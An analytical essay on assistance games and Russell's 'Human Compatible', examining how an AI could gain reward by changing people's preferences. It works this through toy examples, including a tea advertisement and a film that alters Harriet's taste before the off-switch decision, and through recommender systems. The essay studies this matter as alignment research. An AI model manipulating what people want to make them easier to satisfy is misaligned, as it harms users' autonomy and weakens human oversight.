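# How assistance-game researchers have dealt with preferences that AI can change, since 2019

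## Assistance games and the assumption that preferences stay fixed

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the outset what produces it, so the machine has to infer this from the person's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which originally took the paper's title as its name (CIRL for short). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the paper and based his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on the same idea.

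The 2016 model simplifies by fixing a person's preferences before the first move. Real preferences change, and machines can change them. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user of a video or news site sees next, may change what the user wants over some months. A machine rewarded for satisfying preferences can then succeed by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what it can give. The model includes only the first possibility, so it offers no guidance about the second.

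### Russell's three principles

Russell sets his approach against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers hand a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. His objection is that people can seldom write an objective down completely and correctly. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the alternative from *Human Compatible* as three principles:

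1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The approach relies mainly on the machine's uncertainty about these preferences, because a machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, while an unsure machine can treat the attempt as evidence that it has misread the person. The essay lists formal results showing that, under certain assumptions about the machine's prior beliefs, a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human, and a machine that is uncertain about the human's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched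 off.

The first principle, though, doesn't specify when the preferences must be held. If a person wants one thing on Monday and another on Friday, "human preferences" could mean either, and the choice matters a good deal when the machine caused the change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any attempt to align AI with that principle is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change what people prefer. Russell was aware of the difficulty, and his essay lists the plasticity of human preferences among its open problems.

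### The game of 2016

The formal definition puts a human and a machine in a shared world. Its parts are:

- a set S of world states s, and a set of actions for each player, A^H for the human and A^R for the machine (a "robot" in the paper);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, where each θ stands for one thing the human might want;
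- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a draw from P₀ that sets the initial state and θ, and only the human sees θ. On every turn, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. Then T produces the next state. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

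θ appears in the opening draw and in the reward function, and nowhere in T. Whatever the two players do, T returns a new s and nothing else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the parameters "static" and use the word to set them apart from the changing world state. The definition has lasted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper from July 2026, still draws the starting state and the goal together from P₀ and still has transitions that act on the state alone.

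Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the machine. An example from the 2016 paper shows how, with arithmetic from Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. A woman values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The machine initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, she earns $1.02, but the machine infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only $1.00, but the machine makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00, about four dollars more.

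Her first move teaches the machine something useful only because her preference stays fixed. The move reveals a value of θ, and the same value is later used to score what the machine produces. If the machine's output could make her prefer staples, $51.00 would no longer obviously be the better result.

### From two players to one

Problems in which two cooperating players hold different information are generally extremely hard to solve, and general-purpose algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are less hard because they can be reduced to problems with a single decision-maker.

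An assistance game can be restated as a problem for an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but does not see θ. On each turn the coordinator gives the machine an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her private θ, and the coordinator watches what she does and updates a probability distribution over θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of one agent planning in a world that it cannot fully see. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible preferences. Because the problem is a POMDP, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

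The proof depends on θ staying fixed, since the human's only private information is one observation she makes before the first move. The number of rules still makes the problem hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) count |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| options per turn for the coordinator in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their kitchen example, each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, so two possible recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 options, and ten would give more than four million. Their algorithm works out the human's best reply directly and discards every other rule, which leaves only the machine's four actions to search.

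The same paper writes out how the pair (s, θ) moves:

P((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a^H, a^R) = T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · 1(θ′ = θ)

The last factor expresses the assumption that preferences stay fixed. It equals 1 if the new preference is identical to the old one and 0 otherwise, so any path on which the person's preference changes has probability zero.

Deleting the factor that keeps θ fixed would let actions change θ as they change s. POMDPs allow this, since any part of a hidden state may change, but it makes the reward harder to define. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, distinguishes two readings of the proposal. The first uses the θ of each moment to score that moment. This choice is contestable, because it can reward a machine for steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. The second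 leaves open which θ to use for scoring, so the designer still has to decide. Once somebody has chosen a way to score whole histories, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward, but that choice cannot be derived from the mathematics.

### Tea or coffee

A toy example shows why the assumption of fixed preferences matters. A guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong drink 0. A machine that guesses scores 0.5 on average. A machine that asks always serves the right drink, but asking subtracts 0.1, perhaps because it is a nuisance, so the machine scores 0.9. This is a complete assistance game, and the machine does what Russell hopes for by asking when it is uncertain.

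The example can also include an action outside the 2016 definition. For 0.05, the machine can advertise tea, which turns every guest into a tea drinker. It then serves tea.

| What the machine does | Score by the original preference | Score by the later preference |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asks, then serves | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Advertises tea, then serves tea | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Advertising scores higher than asking when judged by what the guest wants at the moment of drinking, but lower than a blind guess when judged by what the guest wanted on arrival. The two scores differ only for guests who arrived wanting coffee. For each of them, advertising scores 0.95 by the later preference and −0.05 by the original one.

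Even if nine guests in ten arrived wanting coffee, advertising would still earn 0.95 by the later preference and come out ahead, while its score by the original preference would fall to 0.05. Combining the two standards requires someone to choose how much weight each gets. With the earlier mix of guests, if the later preference gets weight w and the original one gets the rest, advertising earns 0.45 + 0.5w, which exceeds 0.9 when w is above 0.9.

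The advertisement also defeats the safeguard that Russell's second principle was meant to provide. The machine can become equally certain about θ by asking the person or by changing θ with the advertisement, and its belief about θ looks the same in both cases. Once it is certain, it has no further reason to ask or to defer.

None of this can happen in the original game. A designer could add an action called "advertise tea", but the transition function T would let it change only the state s. The action could put a poster on the wall, but it couldn't change the guest's taste. The guest's original and later preferences are always the same θ, so the designer never has to specify which one counts.

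### Wants, beliefs and reports

Preference change means a change in what a person wants, but other changes can look the same from outside. If the machine tells the coffee drinker that the coffee is stale, he may choose tea because his belief about the coffee has changed, though he still prefers good coffee. If he says "tea is fine" to avoid a fuss, only his report has changed. His preferences, θ, stay the same in both cases.

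Writers on the subject often blur these. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that "preference" sometimes covers beliefs, moods and even personality traits. Like Franklin and colleagues, they define the word broadly themselves, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. Researchers learn about preferences either by asking people (stated preferences) or by watching their choices (revealed preferences), and both methods can mislead. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that an observer cannot infer both how rational a person is and what the person prefers without adding normative assumptions. This is awkward for the third principle, because when a machine sees a guest switch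 to tea, several explanations fit that behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, respond by loosening the standard for what counts as a preference. Their θ stands for a person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything inside the person that affects how he evaluates an outcome. In practice, θ is whatever the best available learning method infers. Such methods may infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count a corrected belief, or a full stomach after breakfast, as a new preference, but they doubt that anyone can reliably filter such things out. Results about "changing preferences" in this literature therefore often cover more than preferences in the strict sense, and a measured shift is weaker evidence of a changed want than it looks.

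People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences, including preferences about how their tastes may be changed. Ashton and Franklin's standard example is the guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys but wishes he did not. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Franklin and colleagues add that how a preference changes matters as well as what it becomes, so a person may welcome a new taste that comes from learning but resent the same taste if subliminal messages produced it.

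A guest who has been trying to give up coffee might be grateful for the tea advertisement. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that a causal analysis of who changed whom cannot. They concede that a system that follows meta-preferences could try to change those instead. The 2016 game cannot represent meta-preferences because its reward function scores only states and actions, not changes from one θ to another.

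### When influence is manipulation

Manipulation by machines has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead describes it by four features, and this report uses the word in that sense. The system has an incentive if influencing the person raises the reward it receives in training. (The 2024 theory tests for a related property, the influence incentive, by comparing every optimal policy with doing nothing.) The system has intent if it can be understood as planning around the effect of its behaviour on some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. Its influence is more covert the less the person is aware of how the system is trying to change them. Finally, the influence may cause harm.

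The tea advertisement shows why each feature is hard to apply. The incentive exists only if the designers score by the later preference rather than the original one. Intent depends on why the machine advertised, and the 2023 authors are reluctant to call it manipulation if the machine came across the action while exploring at random. Covertness depends on what the guest knows. If he sees what the poster is for and goes along with it, they class it as persuasion, and if he objects, as coercion. Ashton and Franklin disagree and hold that people can be manipulated even when they fully understand the manipulation.

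Harm is the most contested of the four because it needs a baseline. If the baseline is the person as he was before using the system, every change counts as harm, even when a news service leaves a reader better informed. If the baseline is how he would have changed without the system (his natural shift), someone has to decide what "without" means. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. There is also no guarantee that people would change for the better on their own.

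Either preference change or manipulation can therefore occur without the other. A lie about stale coffee can be manipulation even if it leaves θ unchanged, since Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. A music appreciation course changes what its students want, but it does not manipulate them, because they signed up for that change.

### Kept, worked around, repaired, abandoned

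Work since 2019 has treated the fixed-preference assumption in different ways, and four verdicts cover them.

A model keeps the assumption if θ stays fixed or changes only for reasons outside the game. For example, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the machine cannot influence it. They call this the oblivious setting, as opposed to an adaptive one in which preferences may respond to what has happened in the game.

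A designer can work around the assumption by adding a penalty or a constraint to a model that cannot itself judge the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where they penalise a recommender for pushing users outside a region of "safe shifts". In the tea example, any penalty above 0.05 on advertising makes the machine return to asking, even when outcomes are scored by the later preference. The penalty is the same whether the guest resents the advertisement or hoped for it.

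A repaired assistance game must let the machine's actions change θ, specify which θ counts in the objective, and preserve some guarantee, for example that the person does no worse than if the machine had stayed idle. Deleting the factor 1(θ′ = θ) meets only the first condition. Scoring by the guest's original preference would meet the first two, but a guest who came to love tea for good reasons of his own would still get coffee.

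The assumption that preferences stay fixed is dropped if the machine no longer aims to satisfy preferences. It might instead serve what a good host ought to serve, or what is best for the guest's health, and treat his stated wish as one piece of evidence among several. The advertisement could still change his taste, but the machine would gain nothing merely by making him easier to please.

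## What Human Compatible said about preferences that change

In chapter 1 of *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes social media recommender systems as a real counterpart to the tea advertisement, and presents them as a harm that has already happened. In chapter 9, he returns to changing preferences as a difficulty for his own proposal, and is far less sure of himself. Evidence about users could refute the claim in chapter 1, but chapter 9 is mostly about what a helpful machine ought to do, which no study of users can settle.

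### The click-through argument

The argument on pages 8 and 9 runs as follows:

1. Companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of him.
2. An algorithm can raise that probability by finding items the user already likes, but it can also do so by changing the user until his clicks become more predictable.
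3. A more predictable user brings in more revenue, because the algorithm can keep feeding him items that he is likely to click on.
4. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
5. The algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, so as to increase its own reward.

Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. The algorithms can have these effects without understanding people, because they only have to try things and repeat what worked. On page 139, he writes that they cannot reason about human behaviour and do not even know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist.

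The argument works only if the changed users click more often and the algorithm gives up some clicks now to change them. "Predictable" is not quite the right word for such users, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing.

Suppose a moderate reader clicks on 50% of all political articles, while a partisan clicks on 90% of those from his own side. Turning the moderate into a partisan takes 20 articles that he clicks on only 30% of the time. Over n articles, an algorithm gets an average of 0.5n clicks if it leaves him alone and 6 + 0.9(n − 20) if it converts him. Converting him gets more clicks once n exceeds 30, and over 100 articles it gets 78 instead of 50. But an algorithm that maximizes only the next click will never start converting him, because he is less likely to click on the articles that would do it.

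In the endnote to this passage, Russell specifies which algorithms would behave this way. Simple supervised learning, which fits a model to past clicks, may not, unless a company combines it with A/B testing, where it tries versions on live users and keeps the better one. In the example, testing matters because a company that compares versions over 100 articles will keep the one that converts readers, even if nobody there has noticed the conversion. Russell adds that bandit algorithms (which learn by trying items and recording the response) and reinforcement learning (which learns from rewards over a sequence of actions) "will have this effect" if they represent the user's state, either explicitly or through the user's history.

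This is plausible for reinforcement learning, provided that the system counts enough future clicks, but it looks too strong for bandits. Standard bandits optimize for the immediate payoff, so their objective doesn't favor showing the first of those 20 unpopular articles, although they might still change users by accident.

Neither the endnote nor the main text cites measurements of users. Step 4 has little support beyond the remark that it is hard to imagine which articles would reliably attract die-hard centrists. The passage makes a reasonable case that such a mechanism could exist, but it states the political consequences as fact without showing that the mechanism produced them. Researchers later studied real users to see whether feeds change them.

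Russell gives a somewhat different account on page 105. A system tailors messages to a person's reading habits, observes whether the person reads them and follows the links, and so gets better at making them "believe different things". Russell writes that content selection has affected political opinions in this way. Changing what people believe is different from changing what they want, so even if this account is right, it does not establish the change in preferences that the argument on page 8 requires.

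### What the proofs take for granted

Between the two discussions, Russell sets the problem aside. On page 174 he notes that preferences must change, since adults do not have the ones they were born with, but he assumes "for now" that it is reasonable to treat them as stable. On page 189 he lists "more-or-less stable preferences" among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home". He adds that the plasticity of preferences seriously challenges the idea of provably beneficial AI.

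The proof sketches that follow all rely on this assumption. They feature a robot, Robbie, and its human owner, Harriet. In the off-switch game, Robbie can book Harriet a hotel whose net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie explains the plan and lets Harriet stop it, she stops it 40% of the time, for a value of 0, and otherwise approves a hotel worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

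In the general proof, let u be the value of the plan to Harriet and P(u) Robbie's probability density over u. The expected value of acting at once is the integral of u·P(u) over all u. The expected value of deferring is the same integral over positive u only, because Harriet blocks the plan otherwise. Removing the negative part cannot lower the total, so Robbie never loses by deferring.

This treats u as a fact about Harriet that Robbie can discover but not alter. Suppose Robbie can also show her a film beforehand, which tells her nothing new but gives her a taste for grand hotels. She then values any booking 20 points more, so the values run from −20 to +80. Harriet approves 80% of bookings, at an average of 40, so showing the film and then asking is worth 32 by her new taste. By her old taste it is worth 16, less than the 18 from asking without the film, because she now accepts hotels she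 would previously have refused.

The theorem still holds in this version. After the film, deferring is worth 32 and booking outright is worth 30, so Robbie lets Harriet decide whether to switch it off. But she makes that decision with preferences that Robbie has changed.

Russell comes closer to changing preferences on page 201, where Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. A robot that assumes she has a single value for them can never learn her actual preference. His general remedy is to let the robot consider more possibilities. That works here because Harriet's values follow a fixed rule. It would also let the robot learn a rule such as "prefers grand hotels after seeing the film". The robot would then know how to change Harriet's taste, but not which taste to serve. In an endnote on extending the off-switch game, Russell suggests that the next case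 to study might be a Harriet whose preferences "have not yet been formed".

### Change over time

Chapter 9, "Complications: Us", reaches the subject on page 240, after dealing with conflicts between people and with human irrationality. Russell starts with changes in the preferences of whole societies. He argues that nobody today would want machines to enforce the preferences of ancient Rome, and that later generations may be equally repelled by how people now treat animals. He regards this problem as solved, because his three principles require machines to serve the current preferences of current humans and so accommodate such changes "in a natural way".

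In an endnote, Russell considers the objection that people in 2019 might want machines in 2099 to uphold 2019 preferences, rather than the shallow preferences of people living then. He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments, and sides with the people of 2099 because they will have to live with the consequences.

In Human Compatible, Russell writes that family, culture, employers and the media all shape what people want. He doubts, for example, that every supporter of the Third Reich began as a genocidal sadist. Machines will also change people's preferences, whether or not their designers intend it, because they change people's experiences and experiences change preferences. Russell rejects the simplest safeguard, a rule that machines must never change what anyone wants, because any useful robot would break it.

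Russell separates preference change from what he calls preference update, in which a person learns what her preferences already were. His example of an update is the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tasted one, so he would learn from a first bite whether he liked it. He treats this uncertainty as manageable and cites an algorithm by Lawrence Chan and colleagues for helping people who are still learning what they like. Preference change, as in his extreme examples of drugs and brain surgery, adds no evidence about existing preferences.

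Russell gives two reasons why preference change is a problem, and resolves neither. One is that it is unclear whose preferences should count when a decision changes the person who makes it. People's views about medical treatment at the end of life often shift dramatically once they fall seriously ill, and Russell asks whether doctors should follow the earlier wish or the later one if the illness has not damaged the patient's judgement. He also cites Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The earlier preference plainly takes priority there, but only because the Sirens have bewitched Ulysses, which is not true of a patient who has changed her mind.

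The other puzzle is whether it can be rational to choose an experience that will change your preferences. Suppose Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B. Afterwards she would choose B, which she does not now want. Russell finds no obvious rational basis for going through with the experience. There is at least one exception. If Harriet can never have A, and cares about being content, she has a reason to learn to like B. This exception is awkward because a machine that can supply only B has much the same reason to teach her to like it.

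On page 243 Russell explains that a machine might try to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He cites the click-through example from chapter 1, but the comparison understates his problem. He can blame the harm from a social media algorithm on a badly chosen objective, which is to get clicks. A machine that follows his first principle has an incentive to change people's preferences even when its objective is the intended one, as in the tea example, unless something else in its design removes that incentive.

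### Preferences about changing

Russell offers "one possible solution", which is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about the processes that might change their preferences. He focuses on the processes rather than the results because wanting one's preferences to change in a given direction often amounts to having the new preference already. For example, if Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake in it, and she needs help acting on that preference.

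Russell has in mind processes such as travelling widely, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and going away for a while to think. He calls them preference-neutral, meaning that the person does not expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. They resemble an experiment whose result she cannot know beforehand but from which she expects to benefit. This eases the puzzle about rationality a little, because Harriet may have a reason to take a journey that might make her prefer B, even though she has no reason to take a pill that will. Russell points out that neutrality alone isn't enough, since hitting yourself on the head might also be neutral, but few people expect it to improve their preferences.

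Whether a process is neutral depends on who forecasts its effects, which makes neutrality a flawed test. Suppose Harriet is willing to take any of three trips and thinks each is equally likely to leave her preferring the city or the country. Robbie has data on millions of travellers showing that one of the trips leaves nine in ten visitors preferring the country, where Harriet would be easier to please. All three trips are neutral by Harriet's forecast, but Robbie can still steer her preferences by choosing which one she takes. Designers could require a process to be neutral by the machine's forecast as well as hers, but then a machine that predicted people well could recommend almost nothing.

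Meta-preferences can change too. After ten years with Robbie, Harriet may come to believe that a machine's guidance is the best way for a person to grow, and she would then be permitting Robbie to influence her in almost any way. Asking how she would want her meta-preferences to change raises the same problem, because those wishes can change as well. Designers could stop the regress by holding Robbie to the meta-preferences Harriet had before Robbie arrived, but this would be the unamendable constitution that Russell rejects on behalf of the people of 2099.

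There is also a problem of evidence, because under the third principle Robbie learns what Harriet wants from what she does, and what she does depends partly on Robbie. Suppose Robbie plays opera for her every evening, and after a year she puts it on herself. She may have discovered a taste she always had, or the year of opera may have created it. If the two explanations predict her behaviour equally well, Bayes' rule leaves Robbie's odds unchanged, so if they began at 3 to 1 in favour of discovery, they are still 3 to 1. Comparing her with people who never heard opera would not settle the matter, since some of them may have the same undiscovered taste.

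There is even less evidence about meta-preferences, because people seldom get to choose between ways of being influenced. Russell allows hypothetical choices to count as evidence, so Robbie could ask Harriet which she would choose. It would then have only her answer, which its past influence on her and the wording of its question may both have biased.

Russell presents all this as a direction for research. He argues that designers need to understand how preferences form, if only to avoid changing them by accident. But he recognizes that the same knowledge will tempt people to engineer preferences for a "better" world. Some of this appeals to him, such as letting every high-school student live for a few months in at least two other cultures. On page 231 he suggests that daily contact with altruistic machines might make people more altruistic. He finds the idea of machines helping to reduce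 sadism, pride and envy tempting, but urges "extreme caution".

### Which Harriet counts

In *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a newcomer to the field works through the last third of *Human Compatible* and asks what would stop the machine from controlling people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The newcomer takes Russell's answer to be that the machine should optimise "the reward itself" rather than a proxy, but finds this hard to believe because even people act on proxies.

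That answer resembles a passage on page 208, where Russell discusses a different problem. Rats that can stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever will press it until they collapse, and a machine that learns from human approval might similarly force people to approve of everything. In an assistance game, approval is only evidence of the actual reward, so a machine that fakes approval loses information and gains nothing. This is a good reply to the worry that Robbie will force Harriet to say she is pleased. It does not help if Robbie changes what pleases her, because the actual reward, judged by her new preferences, also goes up. The best reply to the newcomer's question is the proposal about meta-preferences on page 243, which has the weaknesses already described.

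People want one thing now and another a minute later, which raises the question of which moment the machine should optimise for. *Human Compatible* allows an answer because Russell defines preferences over whole future lives, as if a person could watch two films of the life ahead and pick one. He also says that how a person reaches an outcome matters as well as the outcome itself. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, her robot Robbie should not carry her to the summit, because she wants the challenge. By the same reasoning, she can reject a film in which Robbie remoulds her until she is easy to please, even if she looks perfectly happy in the last scene. Her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about what she comes to prefer, are then an ordinary part of her preferences, and Russell's first principle needs no new wording to cover them.

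One objection to Russell's thought experiment is that nobody could take in so many possible lives. He concedes that it is impossible to carry out, but thinks a clear preference would often emerge long before all the details were filled in. A more serious difficulty is that the choice between films of possible lives depends, in his words, on "who you are now". A robot that followed this choice would hold Harriet at sixty to what she wanted at thirty. But when Russell discusses future generations in 2099, he says machines should serve whatever preferences are current, and a robot that did this for Harriet would again have a motive to change her preferences. He does not explain how to combine this standard with the one he uses to define preferences.

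The wording of the first principle therefore stays the same, but its meaning is unsettled. Chapter 9 qualifies the principle in another way. On page 220, Russell writes that AI researchers should not be deciding what human preferences ought to be, but on page 229 he thinks it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against preferences for other people's suffering. If designers may discount a preference because of its content, they could also discount one because of how it arose, such as a taste that the machine itself had created.

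Russell does not build that rule, or any other rule about preference change, into a model. The proofs in chapter 8 assume that preferences are fixed. Chapter 9 sketches a possible solution but does not define a game in which Robbie's actions can change θ.

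## What Russell and his colleagues said in later essays, talks and position papers

Since *Human Compatible*, Russell has restated his proposal in essays, lectures, interviews and a textbook. These restatements can be compared on three points: whether he accepts that preferences change, whether he accepts that a machine built to assist people could gain by changing their preferences, and what remedy he offers. Russell often accuses social media algorithms of changing their users, but that criticism doesn't apply to his own design, because those algorithms are designed to maximize clicks, not to assist people.

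Some of the restatements were for a general audience. Quanta Magazine published a long article on Russell's ideas, with interviews, in January 2020. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio talks. A review in the New Statesman (2021) quotes the first lecture, and the fourth was about human control over increasingly capable AI, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). The World Economic Forum (2022) interviewed him in June 2022.

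He wrote and spoke for students and researchers as well. Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used, dropped their earlier assumption that a machine knows its objective. Slides are available from a September 2020 lecture by Russell, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, and a blog has posted a partial transcript of a Berkeley talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023). His fullest discussion of changing preferences after the book comes in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*. He returned to the subject briefly at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, in Russell (2024), *AI: What If We Succeed?*

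Less material dates from 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the main American association of AI researchers gave Russell a $25,000 prize for his work on the foundations of "provably beneficial AI" (AAAI, 2025). Two interviews followed in autumn 2026. One was The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). The other was ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, in Estonian.

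In the table, "silent" means only that the matter does not come up. It is neither a concession nor a denial.

| Date | Text | Do preferences change? | Could an assistant gain by changing them? | Remedy for this problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Article in Quanta Magazine | Yes | Yes | Learn people's meta-preferences |
| September 2020 | Lecture slides by Russell | Only in that social media modifies people | Silent | Silent |
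| 2021 | Preface by Russell and Norvig | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| December 2021 | First Reith Lecture, as the New Statesman quotes it | Only in that social media modifies people | Silent | Silent |
| Spring 2022 | *If We Succeed* | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2022 | *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* | Yes | Yes | None; an open problem |
| June 2022 | Interview with the World Economic Forum | Yes, under constant nudging | Silent | No more "free pass" for algorithms |
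| April 2023 | Partial transcript of *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| July 2024 | FAR.AI talk by Russell | Yes | Yes | None; reports some progress |
| October 2026 | Interview with The Information, as InternetUA summarised it | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| November 2026 | Summary of the interview with ERR Novaator | Silent | Silent | Silent |

In four of the eleven pieces, the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, and in none is the answer to either question no. The second yes is the journalist's paraphrase in the Quanta article, but Russell's own in the other three. Only the Quanta article includes a remedy designed for preferences that change, and it is the one from the book, published a few months earlier. Russell raises the problem in the two essays of 2022 and in the FAR.AI talk, but he neither repeats nor withdraws the proposal about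 meta-preferences.

### The essays of 2022

In *If We Succeed*, Russell returns to the plasticity of preferences, including the book's puzzle about whether it can be rational to let them change. He adds that people probably acquire preferences partly by a process like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers the goal that would explain the behaviour it observes. On this view, people absorb preferences that would explain what those around them do.

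If he is right, a household robot, Robbie, could infer his owner Harriet's preferences from her behaviour while she picks up preferences from his. He could then change what she wants without planning to or being rewarded for it. Russell does not draw this conclusion. He worries instead that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences, through subtle changes to her surroundings, until they are easier to satisfy. He compares this with the way culture and propaganda shape people to fit existing power structures.

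He also asks which version of a person the machine should help: the one in 2022, the one in 2035, or some average over time. An average rewards a machine for changing preferences early. In the tea example, advertising beats asking once the guest's later preference gets more than 90% of the weight. Suppose designers weight each preference by how long the guest holds it between 2022 and 2035. If the machine changes his preference within the first 15 months, he holds the new one for more than 90% of those 13 years, so advertising scores higher than asking.

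Russell leaves the question open. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers can overcome all these obstacles, and discusses misuse and the danger that people will grow feeble as machines take over their work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell separates the philosophical problem of how to decide for someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change them. The practical problem is narrower than the one that meta-preferences were meant to solve, because a machine with no incentive to change Harriet's preferences could still change them by accident. If it had learned which influences she objected to, it could try to avoid them.

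Russell's claims about social media also become a little more cautious. In the book he listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in this essay he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. He still states as fact that the algorithms learn to manipulate people, citing a Wired article he co-wrote. He tells the World Economic Forum that hundreds of nudges a day can move people's beliefs, preferences and opinions a long way. That list at least distinguishes beliefs from preferences, which his click-through argument did not.

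### What the claims of proof leave out

Russell often claims a proof when he presents his proposal, but his qualifications vary. One of the September 2020 slides reads "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial" without stating any assumptions. Another lists the ways the basic theory needs extending, including to many humans and to irrational ones, but the list doesn't include humans whose preferences change. In the FAR.AI talk, he says he thinks researchers can prove "under certain assumptions" that people will be happy with the result, but he doesn't name the assumptions.

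Both 2022 essays are more specific about the assumptions, which concern the "support and bias" of the machine's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different preferences before it has observed anything. The support is the set of preferences with a probability above zero. If a machine assigns zero probability to its guest wanting coffee, it can never learn that the guest wants it. Bias is a systematic error in the probabilities.

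Neither condition requires preferences to stay fixed, because the game's definition already guarantees that they do. A variant of the tea example shows what happens without that guarantee. Suppose the cupboard contains only tea, one guest in fifty wants it, and the machine's prior is exactly right, with full support and no bias. Pouring tea for everyone scores 0.02 per guest. Advertising first subtracts 0.05 but gives a net score of 0.95 by the guests' later preferences, so a machine scored that way will advertise. By the guests' original preferences, the score is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which is worse than having no machine.

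Russell's only condition for the off-switch result in *If We Succeed* and the 2023 talk is the robot's uncertainty. The gap that Robbie's film exposed in that result therefore remains.

### After 2022

At a FAR.AI event in 2024, Russell called the plasticity of human preferences "one of the major philosophical problems" for assistance games and said that machines should not satisfy people's preferences by manipulating those preferences. He reported some progress in understanding the problem but gave no details. That year he also co-wrote a formal paper on rewards that AI can influence.

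The rest of the talk covers other ways to make AI safe. One is the "formal oracle", a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. Russell says such a system could not lie to people or try to manipulate them. It would avoid the problem of changing preferences, but only because it would no longer be an assistant in the sense of the 2016 game. Russell also wants governments to set red lines that developers must prove their systems will not cross, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. None of his examples concerns changing what people want. He wants red lines clear enough that violations can be detected automatically, and nobody has yet drawn a line that clear between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

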